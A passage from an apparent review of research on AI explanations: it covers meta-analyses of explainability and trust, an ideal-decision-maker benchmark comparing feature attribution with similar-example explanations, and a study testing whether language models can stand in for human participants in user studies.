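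The new result on explanations provides little evidence about explanations that use SHAP scores or similar loan applicants. *AutoAnalysis* includes only generative AI, such as chatbots, and excludes the simple predictive models and simulated AI that most experiments on attribution and similar examples use. Many of its tasks also involve writing or other creative work. The comparison is with people who had no AI, so the result may reflect better AI systems in the experiments with explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call these tests exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they examined.

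Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, which would mean that explainability accounts for about 4% of the differences in trust. Results varied considerably from study to study, and 60 of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires. The correlation also cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved.

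The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues and the one by Atf and Lewis don't give separate estimates for feature attribution and similar examples. Haag's 2024 analysis compared types of explanation and found that the type seemed to matter little. But some displays of similar examples reveal the AI's past errors and others hide them, and an average over both would conceal any difference between them. A more useful meta-analysis would pool a and b separately, and sort examples by whether they came with predictions and true outcomes.

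### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

An explanation may fail to raise accuracy because it contains nothing useful or because people fail to use what it contains. To tell these apart, researchers can use decision theory to calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the information on the screen, then compare that benchmark with what people achieved.

The benchmark explains why showing the AI's confidence did not improve people's accuracy in the study by Zhang and colleagues. It did improve trust calibration, since people followed the AI more often when its confidence was high. In a yes-or-no task, an accurate confidence score is never below 50%, because the AI would otherwise have given the other answer. An ideal decision-maker who knows nothing else would therefore accept every recommendation, with or without the score. Participants did have their own opinions,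 but they were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. Even when the AI's confidence was low, it was right in most disagreements, so participants could not have improved on its accuracy by trusting themselves in those cases.

The counts from the income task in the think-aloud study give a rough benchmark for each kind of explanation, based on a simple rule. For feature attribution, the rule is to follow the AI unless the LIME weights nearly cancel out. For similar examples, it is to follow the AI unless it was wrong about both neighbours.

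| Explanation | Always following the AI | Following the simple rule | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 62.5% | 69.2% | 60.6% |
| Similar examples | 62.5% | 75.0% | 71.1% |

Participants achieved about two thirds of the gain available from the rule for examples, and none of the gain from the rule for attribution. In this study, attribution carried a weaker signal than examples did, and participants did not use it. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the rules perform, because they were derived from the same cases they are scored on.

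This benchmark also depends on how many of the model's errors the researchers include. If the model made errors at its usual rate, following the rule for attribution would do worse than always following the AI. Participants who ignored the cancelling weights in the study therefore behaved as they should with the model at its usual error rate.

### Language models in place of participants

Good experiments are expensive, and the number of conditions to compare grows quickly. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley tested whether language models could stand in for human participants. They gave 14 models versions of five earlier user studies and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had.

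One of the five studies was the think-aloud comparison of attribution and examples. Each model judged incomes in 26 blocks of 16 cases, with no AI advice, with advice and attribution, and with advice and two nearest neighbours. In the original study, people did best with neighbours, second best alone and worst with attribution. Kenny and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare the order of the three conditions for each model with the order for people. The correlation is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if they are reversed. It averaged 0.67 over the 14 models and was positive for all of them.

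These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because there are only three conditions. Three of the six possible orders give a correlation of 0.5 or more with the human order, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would reach 0.5 half the time. Four of the models reproduced the human order exactly, and nine scored 0.5, meaning they swapped two neighbouring places. The human order is also uncertain, because it comes from 13 people whose scores working alone and with attribution were too close to tell which condition is better.

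The language models could not replace human participants on the biography task because they were so accurate without advice that explanations could improve little. Kenny and colleagues excluded this task from their main analysis. A language model is also not short of time or paid a few cents per case, so it may not reproduce the shortcuts that explain much of what people do. Running the same model many times shows how much its answers vary, but not how much people differ from one another.

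Kenny and colleagues recommend using such simulations alongside user studies, for instance to choose which explanations to test on people. To test whether labels make similar examples useful, a researcher could first try each set of labels cheaply on the models, then recruit people for the versions whose results differ most. The researcher should add a condition with the AI's prediction alone, which both the original study and the simulation lacked.
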